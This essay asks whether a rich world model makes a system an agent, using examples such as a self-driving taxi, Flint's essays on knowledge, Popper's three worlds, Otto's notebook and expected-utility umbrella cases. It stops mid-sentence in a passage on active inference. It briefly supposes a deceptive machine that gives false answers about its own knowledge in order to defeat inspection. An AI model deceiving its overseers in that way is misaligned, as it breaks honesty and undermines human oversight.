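# Does a rich world model make a system an agent?

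## World models, agents and the question between them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is stored information about an environment that can be used to predict its states or the results of actions in it. A common working definition of an agent is a system that selects its outputs for their expected effects on the world. Capable agents usually have some kind of world model, so it is easy to suppose that a system with a good enough world model would already be an agent or soon become one.

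A printed atlas, a traffic forecasting model and a self-driving taxi can all hold the same facts about a city: its road layout, which streets run one way, and how fast traffic moves on the ring road at each hour of the day. The atlas presents these facts as maps and tables. The forecasting model stores them as numbers fitted to years of sensor readings, and turns the last hour's readings into probabilities for the next hour's congestion. The taxi stores them in its navigation software, which uses them to pick a route and then to steer and brake along it.

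Only the taxi is an agent. It takes the bridge because its software predicts that the bridge will get the passenger to the station sooner than the tunnel would. If it predicted that the tunnel would be faster, it would take the tunnel. The atlas has no outputs to select. The forecasting model is a harder case because its outputs can have large effects. A published forecast of a jam sends drivers onto other roads, which may make the forecast false. But the model does not select its forecasts for their effects. It outputs 70% because a jam followed about 70% of similar readings in the past. All three systems hold the same facts, so the facts alone cannot make the taxi an agent.

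### Senses of "world model"

The phrase has at least three uses, which the atlas, the forecasting model and the taxi happen to illustrate.

In the loosest sense, a world model is a body of facts. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents built on language models, divides such an agent's world model into seven components. One is domain knowledge, described as "facts about the world", which is separate from the components for what tools and actions do and for how the environment responds. Keeping them separate makes sense because, as Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic World Modeling*, static facts with no account of change cannot support control. For example, knowing that solid objects do not pass through one another is not enough to work out where an object will go after a push.

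Other researchers mean a model that predicts the next observation from earlier ones. Many of the video generators called "world models" in computer vision are of this kind. In the third use, the model predicts what will follow from different actions the system might take. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar early formulation by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His machine had a controller and a separate world model, which he trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

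Recent surveys often complain about the resulting confusion. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". *WorldFoundry* (2026) counts the lack of a precise, shared definition as a fundamental obstacle to research. Zidan and colleagues find a narrow definition in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and a much wider one elsewhere, where a world model is a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what would have happened under different conditions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) limits the term to compressed models of how the physical world changes state, and acknowledges in a footnote that other authors use it differently. That definition would rule out a model of how a website responds to clicks, which Chu and colleagues include.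 They also point out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so two reports of progress may be unrelated.

These definitions differ on whether a world model includes a measure of what is desirable, which bears directly on agency. The narrow definition in reinforcement learning pairs a prediction of the next state with a prediction of reward, the score that an action earns. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) likewise includes a reward model as one of three standard parts, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* includes the requirements of the user's task. Chu and colleagues exclude both reward and the procedure that picks actions. The claim that a world model can contain a goal will therefore seem natural to someone who starts from the reinforcement learning definition, but confused to someone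 who starts from Chu and colleagues' definition. Some of the argument over whether world models make systems agents is about what counts as part of the model.

### Predicting what comes next and predicting what an action does

The formal version of the action-predicting sense is a conditional probability:

P(next state | state, action)

For a taxi, the state might be the position and speed of the taxi and every nearby vehicle, and the action might be braking. The model gives a probability for each arrangement of vehicles a moment later. If the action is "keep going" instead, the probabilities should be different. Software can feed a predicted state back into the model with another action to forecast one step further, and can compare whole sequences of actions before the taxi carries out any of them. A real taxi never observes the full state. For example, a parked van may hide a cyclist. Zhu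 therefore also defines a version that replaces the state with the history of observations and actions, and predicts the next observation.

The traffic forecasting model computes something that looks much the same:

P(next observation | past observations)

The current action is missing from the right of the bar. People were acting all the while, of course, since the sensor readings are a record of what thousands of drivers did. The forecast absorbs their choices as an average. By the ordinary rules of probability,

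P(next observation | past) = the sum, over all actions, of P(action | past) × P(next observation | past, action)

where P(action | past) describes how the drivers in the records tended to behave. Zhu gives this averaging as the reason why predictors without actions are of limited use for planning and control, though they can supply valuable prior knowledge to a model that later learns about actions.

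Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is approaching a stationary queue and that recorded drivers in this position braked 95% of the time. Those who braked hit the queue in 1% of cases, and those who did not brake hit it in 80%. Assume too that these figures correctly give the effect of braking. The forecast from past observations alone is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0495, or about a 5% chance of a collision. This is correct for the recorded traffic but useless to a taxi that has yet to decide whether to brake, and a designer who misread it as the risk of not braking would badly underestimate the danger. The taxi needs the separate risks of braking and not braking, 1% and 80%. The average also depends on how often drivers brake. If only half of them did, it would rise to about 40%, even if the cars, the road and the physics of stopping stayed the same.

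Writing an action into the formula does not guarantee that a model has learned what actions do. *OpenWorldLib* warns that many tasks fit the standard formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. A model could accept the action as an input and ignore it. Chu and colleagues describe a test that starts twice from the same state, changes a single action, and measures whether the predicted futures diverge in a way that matters for the task. In a driving model, if the car brakes earlier, the predicted paths of the surrounding traffic should change too. They add that current benchmarks emphasize this property much less than how realistic the output is.

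No model passes such tests perfectly. *World model*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason), argues that an exact match between model and world is too strict to require, since an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its surroundings. A usable definition must therefore allow for some error. It also matters what the error is about, since a taxi's model can be badly wrong about streets the taxi never visits and do less harm than a small mistake about its own brakes.

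### Agents, goals and policies

A goal is what a system favours among possible future states of the world, and a goal-directed system acts to bring the favoured states about. The taxi's goal is for its passenger to reach the address. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation or, in Zhu's more general version, a probability for each action given the history and the task. A policy need not involve explicit forecasting. A machine could follow the policy "stop at red, go at green" with no representation of what happens to cars that run red lights.

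Chu and colleagues distinguish the world model, which is descriptive and approximates how states change under actions, from the planner, which is normative and picks actions to serve an objective. They argue for keeping the two separate on practical grounds. When a taxi arrives late, either the forecast or the objective may have been wrong, and each calls for a different repair. The separation also lets engineers reuse a model, so the same model of a city could serve a taxi or an ambulance.

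A predictor is a system trained only to assign probabilities to observations or statements. The traffic forecasting model is one, and so is a pre-trained model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then rewards or demonstrates the answers and actions the developers want. Commercial chatbots have been through both stages. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues hold that a language model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed with either post-training or a scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and carries out what it outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current AI agents this way, as models joined by scaffolding to tools such as memory and a web browser.

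This raises the question of which object is supposed to be the agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat agency as a property not of the model alone but of the model together with the software around it, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Engineers could run the taxi's world model unchanged on a desktop computer as a forecaster. Definitions of "agent" also vary. Some textbook definitions are loose enough to include a thermostat, while the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires planning, adaptive work over many steps, and little or no human oversight.

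### Sufficient, necessary, or a matter of degree

The question of how world models relate to agency combines three questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

An atlas holds many facts about the world but is not an agent, and much richer world models also seem insufficient for agency. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate many steps ahead without containing a planner. Zhu and Cai, reviewing research up to August 2026, conclude that world models help with training and planning but "do not themselves demonstrate agency". The best case on the other side comes from models that contain more than description. *Active Inference* (2026) takes its title from a theory, originally about brains, that accounts for perception and action with a single model. In models built on that theory, beliefs and preferences together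 drive the selection of actions. It would be odd to deny that such a model is an agent once it is connected to the world, but its agency seems to depend on its preferences as well as its knowledge.

According to the agent foundations page, an agent needs a world model to achieve any kind of goal robustly. Yet reinforcement learning includes many "model-free" methods, which learn a policy directly from experience without building an explicit model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed one in, because the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents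 that see only part of their surroundings, agents that choose their actions partly at random, and agents with a narrower range of skills. These theorems don't support the converse, that a system with an accurate model must be an agent, although the titles make the two claims easy to confuse.

Whether more knowledge makes an existing agent more of one depends on how agency is measured. With better traffic forecasts, the taxi will reach more addresses on time, but its goal stays the same. Fornasiere and colleagues rate agency on three scales: the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness, and its intelligence, which for them includes learning, memory and inference from knowledge. Better forecasts raise only the taxi's intelligence. Zhu and Cai find that people use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer-lived task,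 and access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others, so a model that reasons well may still have no authority to act.

The answers matter in AI safety because some researchers hope to build systems that know a great deal without pursuing any goals. The most developed plan is the Scientist AI, proposed by the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the plan on a distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. If enough knowledge were enough to make a system an agent, the plan could not succeed, because the predictor would become an agent as it learned. If knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for agency, the plan is at least coherent, but the finished predictor would be a component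 that people building agents need. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their guarantees cover only agency that arises within the predictor, not its use as part of an agent.

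## Maps, encyclopedias and notebooks: knowledge without a user

An atlas is not an agent, though people act on the facts in it. Suppose a road atlas gives the clearance under a railway bridge as 3.2 metres, and the driver of a 3.5-metre lorry takes a longer road to avoid it. A surveyor measured the bridge and a cartographer recorded the figure on the map. Months later, the driver retrieved it by opening the atlas at the right page, interpreted the "3.2" as a height limit in metres rather than a weight limit in tonnes, and applied it by comparing it with the lorry's height and turning off. The atlas only stored the figure between the printing and the reading.

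Machines can take over most of this work. A satellite navigation unit that has the lorry's height in its settings can find the bridge, interpret the figure and plan a way round, so the driver only has to steer. A copy of its map file on a disk in a cupboard does no more than the paper atlas did.

Practised readers interpret text without noticing, so interpretation is easy to overlook. *Memento's Revenge*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, describes an example from Terry Dartnall. A person has a chip in their head that gives them access to a treatise on nuclear physics, perhaps in a language they cannot read. They can retrieve the text instantly, but it would be odd to say they know nuclear physics. Dartnall calls such material "sterile text".

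### Why recordings outscore models

A record that does so little may not count as knowledge at all. Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, took up this question in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Flint wanted to find out what a trained machine knows by inspecting its internals, since a deceptive machine might give false answers about its own knowledge. In one of Flint's examples, finding stored videos of the household in a robot vacuum cleaner would be a minor worry, but finding a sophisticated model of human psychology would be a reason to consider switching the machine off, even if it had never acted on the model. Flint wanted a definition of knowledge at the level of physics that an inspector could apply to any region of matter without first assuming that it contained an agent.

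An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures in bits how far a record narrows down the state of the world:

I(record; world) = H(world) − H(world | record)

Here H(world) is the entropy of the world. When all possibilities are equally likely, this is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the true one. H(world | record) is the number of questions that remain, on average, for someone who has the record. If a parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, locating it takes three questions. A photograph that narrows the search to two rooms leaves one question, so it carries two bits of information about the parcel's location.

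If knowledge is measured by mutual information, almost everything has it. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the planet leaves tiny traces on the rock's surface, so the rock steadily gains mutual information with human affairs. One commenter accepted that the rock has knowledge. Flint replied that what matters for safety is "something like action-readiness", which the rock lacks.

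Flint then tried counting only information in orderly digital form, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. That excludes the rock, but a computer that merely records everything it observes still scores higher than a person who forgets the observations and keeps a working model of what caused them. The trouble is general. If software computes a model from recordings and nothing else, then

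I(model; world) ≤ I(recordings; world)

because processing cannot add facts about the world that were not already implicit in the recordings. It usually discards a great many. For example, a year of footage from a traffic camera contains the colour of every passing car, while a table of average speeds by hour contains only a few dozen numbers. A driver planning a journey would much rather have the table. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited time could work out, so it gives no credit for the labour of turning footage into a table. A measure that assumed a reader with limited time and skill could give credit for it, but then the reader would be part of the definition.

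Simplicity doesn't separate the two cases either. Flint compares a piece of wood carved with the moon's path over many nights to a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. The carving is simpler, but the textbook is much more useful for guiding action.

### The kidnapping test

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its use, as whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. To make this precise, Flint imagines a computer that scans the sky for a satellite. It has enough power to transmit only one message, so it must settle on the satellite's position before it transmits. At the start, it has a good chance of eventually succeeding wherever the satellite is. As noisy observations come in, the computer builds up an estimate of the position. Just before transmission, it will succeed if the satellite is at the estimated position and fail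 otherwise.

The computer has therefore become more sensitive to how the world is arranged, which is surprising because people tend to think knowledge makes them more flexible. Flint finds the same pattern in a person from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. The person copes better with modern life, but only because search engines are mostly accurate. If search engines gave false answers, the person would have been better off not learning to use one.

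Flint turns this sensitivity into a test using two go-karts. The planning kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and prepares its turn in advance. The bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course a little. Suppose someone froze the world as each kart entered a right-hand bend and swapped in a left-hand one. The planning kart would take the left bend worse than one it had seen coming, because it had already partly committed to turning right. The bumping kart would take the left bend the same way it always does.

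The general procedure is to let a system spend time in environment A, "kidnap" it into environment B, and compare its performance there with what it would have achieved by starting in B:

shortfall = (performance in B from the start) − (performance in B after time in A)

Flint proposes repeating this for many environments similar to A. The more consistently the kidnapped system does worse, the more knowledge of A it had accumulated.

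The test gives the right result in a case where mutual information does not. A third kart drives like the bumping kart but saves the readings from all its sensors to a hard drive. It has more mutual information with the track than the planning kart. But it never uses the saved readings, so switching a right bend to a left one makes no difference to its driving, and it scores zero.

The test has other problems as a definition. A kart that had worn out its tyres in A would also do worse after the move, even though worn tyres are not knowledge. A kart that had learned how rubber grips wet tarmac could take that knowledge to any track and show no shortfall, unless the experimenter could swap in a world with different physics. The result also depends on the choice of task, since a shortfall has to be measured against a standard of performance. And the test starts with an agent in an environment,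 although Flint had hoped to define knowledge without assuming agents.

### The map that sank

Flint's own counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map or sees a copy. By the kidnapping test, there was no knowledge on board, because no action ever depended on the map. Flint thinks this is wrong, because a visitor to the ship could have watched the crew draw an accurate map. The map would have been just as accurate if the ship had been heading, unknown to its crew, into a storm that was certain to destroy it, so Flint also rejects the reply that the map counts as knowledge because the ship might have survived and used it. The case also matters for the robot vacuum cleaner, since a safety inspector wants to find a worrying model before the machine acts on it.

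In a comment on Flint's essay, Charlie Steiner argues that because we live among people who can read maps, we expect that someone could use a map, and so we class it as knowledge before we see anyone do so. Steiner doubts that examining the map's atoms could reproduce this judgement. The result would be wrong in odd cases unless the examiner also modelled the surroundings to see who might read the map. Flint had resisted a similar suggestion from another commenter with the example of an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, in a form that any intelligent species could decode, which should differ objectively from an ordinary rock. It does differ, but because so many possible readers could decode it, so the example fits Steiner's explanation quite well.

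John Wentworth's comment borrows a model from economics. The usual picture is that agents receive information and then choose an action. Wentworth instead imagines an agent choosing an action for every possible state of the world, with ignorance as a constraint on the choice: if the agent cannot tell two worlds apart, it must act the same way in both. The example is a medieval smith whose iron may have either of two compositions. Suppose there are also two ways to treat it, quenching and slow cooling. That makes four conceivable plans:

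- quench both kinds
- cool both slowly
- quench the first kind and cool the second slowly
- cool the first kind slowly and quench the second

A smith who cannot tell the two kinds of metal apart can follow only the plans that treat both alike. If the smith is given a note whose symbols vary with the metal's composition, and can respond to those symbols, the smith can follow all four plans. How useful the extra plans are depends on what the smith is trying to make.

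Wentworth doesn't apply the model to the ship, but it fits. The map would have let any navigator who had it steer differently along different coastlines. Once the map sank, it no longer loosened a constraint on anyone's choices. The model seems to explain well what was missing, someone with a choice to make, without disputing the map's accuracy. But it shares a weakness with mutual information. A chooser with unlimited computing power would gain as much from the crew's raw measurements as from the finished map, since both distinguish the same coastlines.

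### Popper's objective knowledge

In *Three Worlds*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, the philosopher Karl Popper (1978) distinguishes subjective from objective knowledge. Subjective knowledge consists of a person's mental dispositions, especially expectations, and of particular thought processes. Objective knowledge is the content of theories, which Popper describes as what a translator tries to preserve. He assigns physical things to "world 1", mental states to "world 2" and the products of the human mind, including theories, symphonies and maps, to "world 3". A map is a physical object that embodies some world 3 content. On this view, a sunken map could contain objective knowledge that no living person is aware of.

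Popper argues that content is more than an aspect of somebody's thinking, because theories have consequences nobody has thought of. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 and only afterwards discovered that E = mc² follows from it. Other consequences may never occur to anyone, so they cannot be aspects of anybody's actual thoughts, but they still follow from the theory. Popper makes a similar point about arithmetic, where people invented counting and then discovered that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Contents can also contradict or imply one another, which Popper thinks thought processes cannot do.

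Popper also argues that world 3 is real because theories change the physical world, as relativity did through the atom bomb. A materialist can reply that the physicists' brains and papers were the only causes. This disagreement makes little difference to agency, because Popper also holds that theories affect the physical world only indirectly. A mind must grasp a theory or plan before it leads to action, and maps and plans are "valueless for those who cannot read them". TheCollector's *What Are Karl Popper's Three Worlds?* recounts a thought experiment in which all machines and tools are gone and people have forgotten everything they knew, but the libraries and people's ability to learn from them remain. The knowledge still exists in the libraries, but it would be of no use without that ability.

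World 3 also includes plans of action and computer programmes. The plans for a new airport can specify an aim and every step towards it, yet go unused for decades. A written goal is therefore content too, and it has no effect until someone or something adopts it.

Popper's view that knowledge needs a mind to use it is less convincing now that software can plan a route from a digital map without any person understanding the map at the time. Popper did accept that computers can work out a theory's consequences, if people have built and programmed them. But even if route planning needs no mind, it still needs software in addition to the map.

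### Otto's notebook

The records discussed so far have no user or only an occasional one. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) consider a record whose owner can hardly act without it. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

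Clark and Chalmers support this by imagining a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street. Nothing inside the two bodies explains the difference, so they conclude that part of the belief is outside them.

A common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum after he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory. In ordinary life she uses her memory without having any such belief about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically.

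Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case for their argument, which they don't extend to every book someone opens. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically trusts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though they are less sure that this feature is necessary. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would be a much weaker candidate. Where the conditions hold, they regard the agent as a system made up of the person and the notebook.

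Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to something with being part of it, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Showing that the notebook is part of Otto's mind would require an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognitive processes must involve "non-derived" content, which doesn't get its meaning from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook represents an address only because people have agreed on what the marks mean, whereas Inga's brain states need no such agreement.

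In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answered Adams and Aizawa by replacing their pencil with a neuron. It would be absurd to say that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system thinks there is a spiral in view because it is coupled to the monkey, but no one concludes from this that the neuron is outside the monkey's cognitive system. A system can think even if its individual parts don't. Clark adds that being connected to a system isn't enough to make something part of it, which is why so much of the original paper is about its conditions.

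Clark points out that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa respond that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, but a mental image of them may get its meaning in some other way. Clark also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. Few people would deny that those pictures were part of a Martian's memory.

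The neuron reply answers the joke, since the pencil never had to think. It does not settle whether the notebook is part of Otto or a tool he relies on, because that depends on what makes a process cognitive, which is disputed. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind hypothesis and treats the fallacy charge and the lack of an account of what makes a process cognitive as two of the main criticisms of it. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, take a middle position, rejecting the charge of fallacy but requiring the system as a whole to take responsibility for its "semantic activity". Otto could arguably meet this condition by crossing out an address that proved wrong.

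Keith Butler objects that Otto's brain always makes the final choice, so the notebook lies outside the real cognitive system. Clark replies that the same reasoning would exclude most of the brain. Inga's long-term memory doesn't make her final choices either, but it would be strange to say that it isn't part of her. Clark thus defends counting the notebook as part of Otto by conceding that a part of an agent may never choose anything.

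An encyclopedia with a habitual reader is a weaker case than Otto's notebook. Clark says that a book in a home library would not qualify, and that a phone with Google would fail the condition of automatic trust. A reader who carried an encyclopedia on a phone and consulted it before every relevant decision would come closer, but would not have read most of the articles, let alone accepted them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose criticism Clark also discusses, observes that outside records are in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so users have reason to check what they find. Checking an online encyclopedia for errors and vandalism weakens the case further, because the reader is then evaluating a source, and Inga does not treat her memory that way.

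At most, then, a few familiar and trusted entries might become part of the reader, as the address in Otto's notebook is part of Otto. The agent would be the reader together with those entries. A thousand people could rely on the same encyclopedia article in this way, each for a different purpose, and none of those purposes would belong to the encyclopedia.

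## What a goal and a choice rule add to a model

Two people can learn from the same guidebook that a beach is crowded on Sundays. One goes on Sunday to meet people, and the other waits until Monday to avoid them. They have the same belief, so the belief alone cannot explain why they go on different days.

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Many philosophers now defend some version of this idea, which they call the Humean theory of motivation. Neil Sinhababu divides it into two claims. The first is that every action requires a desire, and that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are the only mental states needed to produce an action. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Law holds in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that the Humean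 claim should cover all cognitive states, including knowledge. On that reading, someone who learns about beaches will not go to one, however much they learn, unless they already want something.

### The shopper and the detective

The usual way to explain the difference between believing and wanting comes from a story the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same. Suppose both lists have "butter" on them, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective should change "butter" to "margarine" on his list, but the shopper should put the margarine back, because changing his list to match the basket would not get him any butter.

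The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Anscombe was comparing the shopping list to the thought behind an intentional action. Philosophers now call the contrast a difference in "direction of fit" and apply it to beliefs and desires. People should revise their beliefs to fit the world, whereas someone with an unsatisfied desire has a reason to change the world. Nobody could tell the two lists apart by their words alone, because they differ in how the shopper and the detective use them.

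Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, turned this into an account of what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, a belief tends to disappear when a person has a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to survive and disposes the person to make the desired thing happen. For example, someone who wants milk in the fridge and believes there is some will drop the belief on seeing an empty shelf, but will still want the milk and may go to the shop. Smith then argues that to have a motivating reason is to have a goal, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and that only desires are such states.

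*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) collects cases that don't fit Smith's account. A driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because experienced drivers know that such puddles are illusions. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, wants the 49ers to win until they start losing, then stops wanting it. Her desire gives way to the facts, as a belief should. Smith could say that a belief gives way only to perceptions the person accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief, so the account would explain belief in terms of belief.

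This is a serious problem for anyone trying to define belief and desire from scratch, but less so for a machine whose designers can look up which stored values change in response to sensor readings and which ones rank the options. A self-driving taxi's software changes the map when it detects a closed street, but when it detects that the taxi is still a mile from the station, it keeps the same destination and the taxi keeps driving.

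### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Anti-Humeans can agree that a belief about a crowded beach motivates nobody by itself, but they think some beliefs can, and moral beliefs are their best candidates. Someone who comes to believe that they ought to visit a sick neighbour may go despite having no wish to see the neighbour and a strong wish to stay at home. Smith (1989) names Mark Platts and John McDowell among the philosophers who hold that cognitive states alone can motivate. They start from two claims that many people find plausible, that moral judgements are beliefs and that making one is enough to give a person some motivation. If both are true, the Humean theory is false.

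A Humean can answer that the visitor also wanted to do the right thing. Cases of severe depression seem to support this answer, since some people with it keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them. An anti-Humean can reply that depression blocks the usual effect of the belief, as it can block the usual effect of a desire.

Smith also argues that no single state could have both directions of fit, because when the world failed to match it, the state would have to both disappear, as a belief does, and persist, as a desire does. But the two directions could apply to different things. The belief that one ought to visit a neighbour has to fit the facts about what one ought to do, and it leads one to make the visit. Noticing that the visit hasn't happened yet is no evidence against the belief. Philip Pettit's reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), likewise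 concludes that Smith's arguments do not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

The Humean theory also becomes trivial if "desire" is defined too broadly. Smith uses the broad term "pro-attitude" to cover hopes, wishes and other states that resemble desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition. The theory would then be true but uninformative about motivation.

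Even if anti-Humeans are right that some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an atlas would not be an agent, because the beliefs they mean are about what one ought to do, not about facts such as the heights of bridges. An encyclopedia of ethics would not be an agent either, because it stores moral sentences without believing them. But on the anti-Humean view, a system that could form moral beliefs might acquire a goal just by learning, which the Humean theory rules out.

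### Probabilities and utilities

Decision theory has a formula with the same division of labour. An agent that follows it chooses the action a that maximises

the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

An action-predicting world model supplies P(outcome | a), the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action a. U(outcome) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent favours it. The choice rule is to choose the action with the largest sum of P(outcome | a) × U(outcome) over all possible outcomes.

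Without utilities U to multiply them by, the probabilities P rank no action above another. If U is the same for every outcome, all the actions tie. Reversing the sign of every utility while leaving P alone reverses the whole ranking. P alone determines only that two actions with exactly the same predicted outcomes must tie, whatever the agent wants. A system can also learn P before it has any relevant U, as rats did when they explored a maze before there was food in it.

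Suppose a woman is about to leave the house and the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance, with a utility of -2 for her, and getting wet has a utility of -10. The umbrella keeps her completely dry. She wants to maximize her expected utility.

| Action | Cost if it rains (0.3) | Cost if it stays dry (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 2 | 2 | 2 |
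| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 3 |

She should carry the umbrella. Her neighbour also puts the chance of rain at 0.3, but he loves walking in the rain. Getting wet is worth +10 to him, and carrying an umbrella is as much of a nuisance for him as for her. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of +3 and carrying it has −2, so he should leave it. They agree about the weather and about what umbrellas do, but they should act differently because they value getting wet differently.

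The choice rule matters too. Suppose the woman's rule was instead to assume that the most likely weather will happen and take the best action for that weather. Dry weather is more likely, so she would leave the umbrella at home and face an expected cost of 3, even though her probabilities and costs have not changed. If she worked out the whole table but had no rule for turning it into an action, she would not choose either option.

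### What a forecast is worth

Now suppose the woman can look at a perfect forecast before she leaves. On the 30% of days when it will rain, she carries the umbrella at a cost of 2. On the other days she leaves it at home and pays nothing. Her expected cost is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Without the forecast it was 2, so the forecast is worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Decision theorists call this the value of information:

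value of a forecast = (lowest expected cost without it) − (expected cost when choosing after seeing it)

The same forecast is worth nothing to someone with only one available action. If the woman has to carry her umbrella, she loses 2 whatever she learns. If she has no umbrella, her expected loss is 3 with or without the forecast. The forecast is also worth nothing to her neighbour, who leaves his umbrella at home whatever it predicts, because he wants to get wet if it rains and has no use for an umbrella if it doesn't.

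Measured by mutual information, the forecast removes about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it will rain, and this amount is the same for everyone. But the forecast is worth 1.4 to the woman and nothing to her neighbour, so the number of bits cannot measure what knowledge adds to an agent.

Imperfect forecasts also show this. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. When it predicts dry weather, the chance of rain falls to about 10%, and the woman can leave her umbrella at home at an expected cost of about 1. When it predicts rain, she carries it. Her overall expected cost is 1.36, so the forecast is worth 0.64. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, a prediction of dry weather still leaves a 22% chance of rain, and leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 2.2, so she should carry it whatever the forecast. The forecast still gives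 her some information about the weather, but it is worth nothing to her because it never changes what she should do.

Knowledge, then, lets an agent fit its actions to circumstances. How much this is worth depends on the agent's options and preferences as well as on how accurate the knowledge is. An agent that follows the expected-utility rule with correct probabilities may gain nothing from free information, but it can't expect to lose from it, since it could always act as it would have without it.

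### Goals as predictions

The strongest objection to separating P from U comes from active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed. In its simplest form, the theory explains perception and action with prediction alone. The brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual input. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the input, which is action. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The arm is still down, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes correct the error by lifting the arm. If all action works like this, a world model seems to be enough to drive action without a utility function.

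Critics reply with the dark room problem. A creature that wanted only to predict its senses correctly should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. Defenders answer that living creatures have some predictions about themselves that are hard to change, such as that their stomachs will be full and their bodies warm. As a creature in a dark room gets hungrier, its prediction error grows, and it can remove the error only by leaving to find food.

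Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish this "optimistic" version of the theory from a later one that includes explicit preferences. They think the optimistic version has trouble explaining how people learn what to want, and cite an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is what makes someone drink. The prediction must resist evidence, or a person who went thirsty for a long afternoon would learn that they don't drink when thirsty. But it must also change as soon as the person learns that the water is contaminated. Writing every such exception into the prediction would make it impossibly complicated. A Humean can explain the change more easily by saying that the person now wants bottled drinks more than tap water, while their other beliefs stay the same.

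The later version ranks possible plans by a quantity called expected free energy. Researchers in this field call the plans "policies", but each one is just a sequence of actions. The calculation has five steps:

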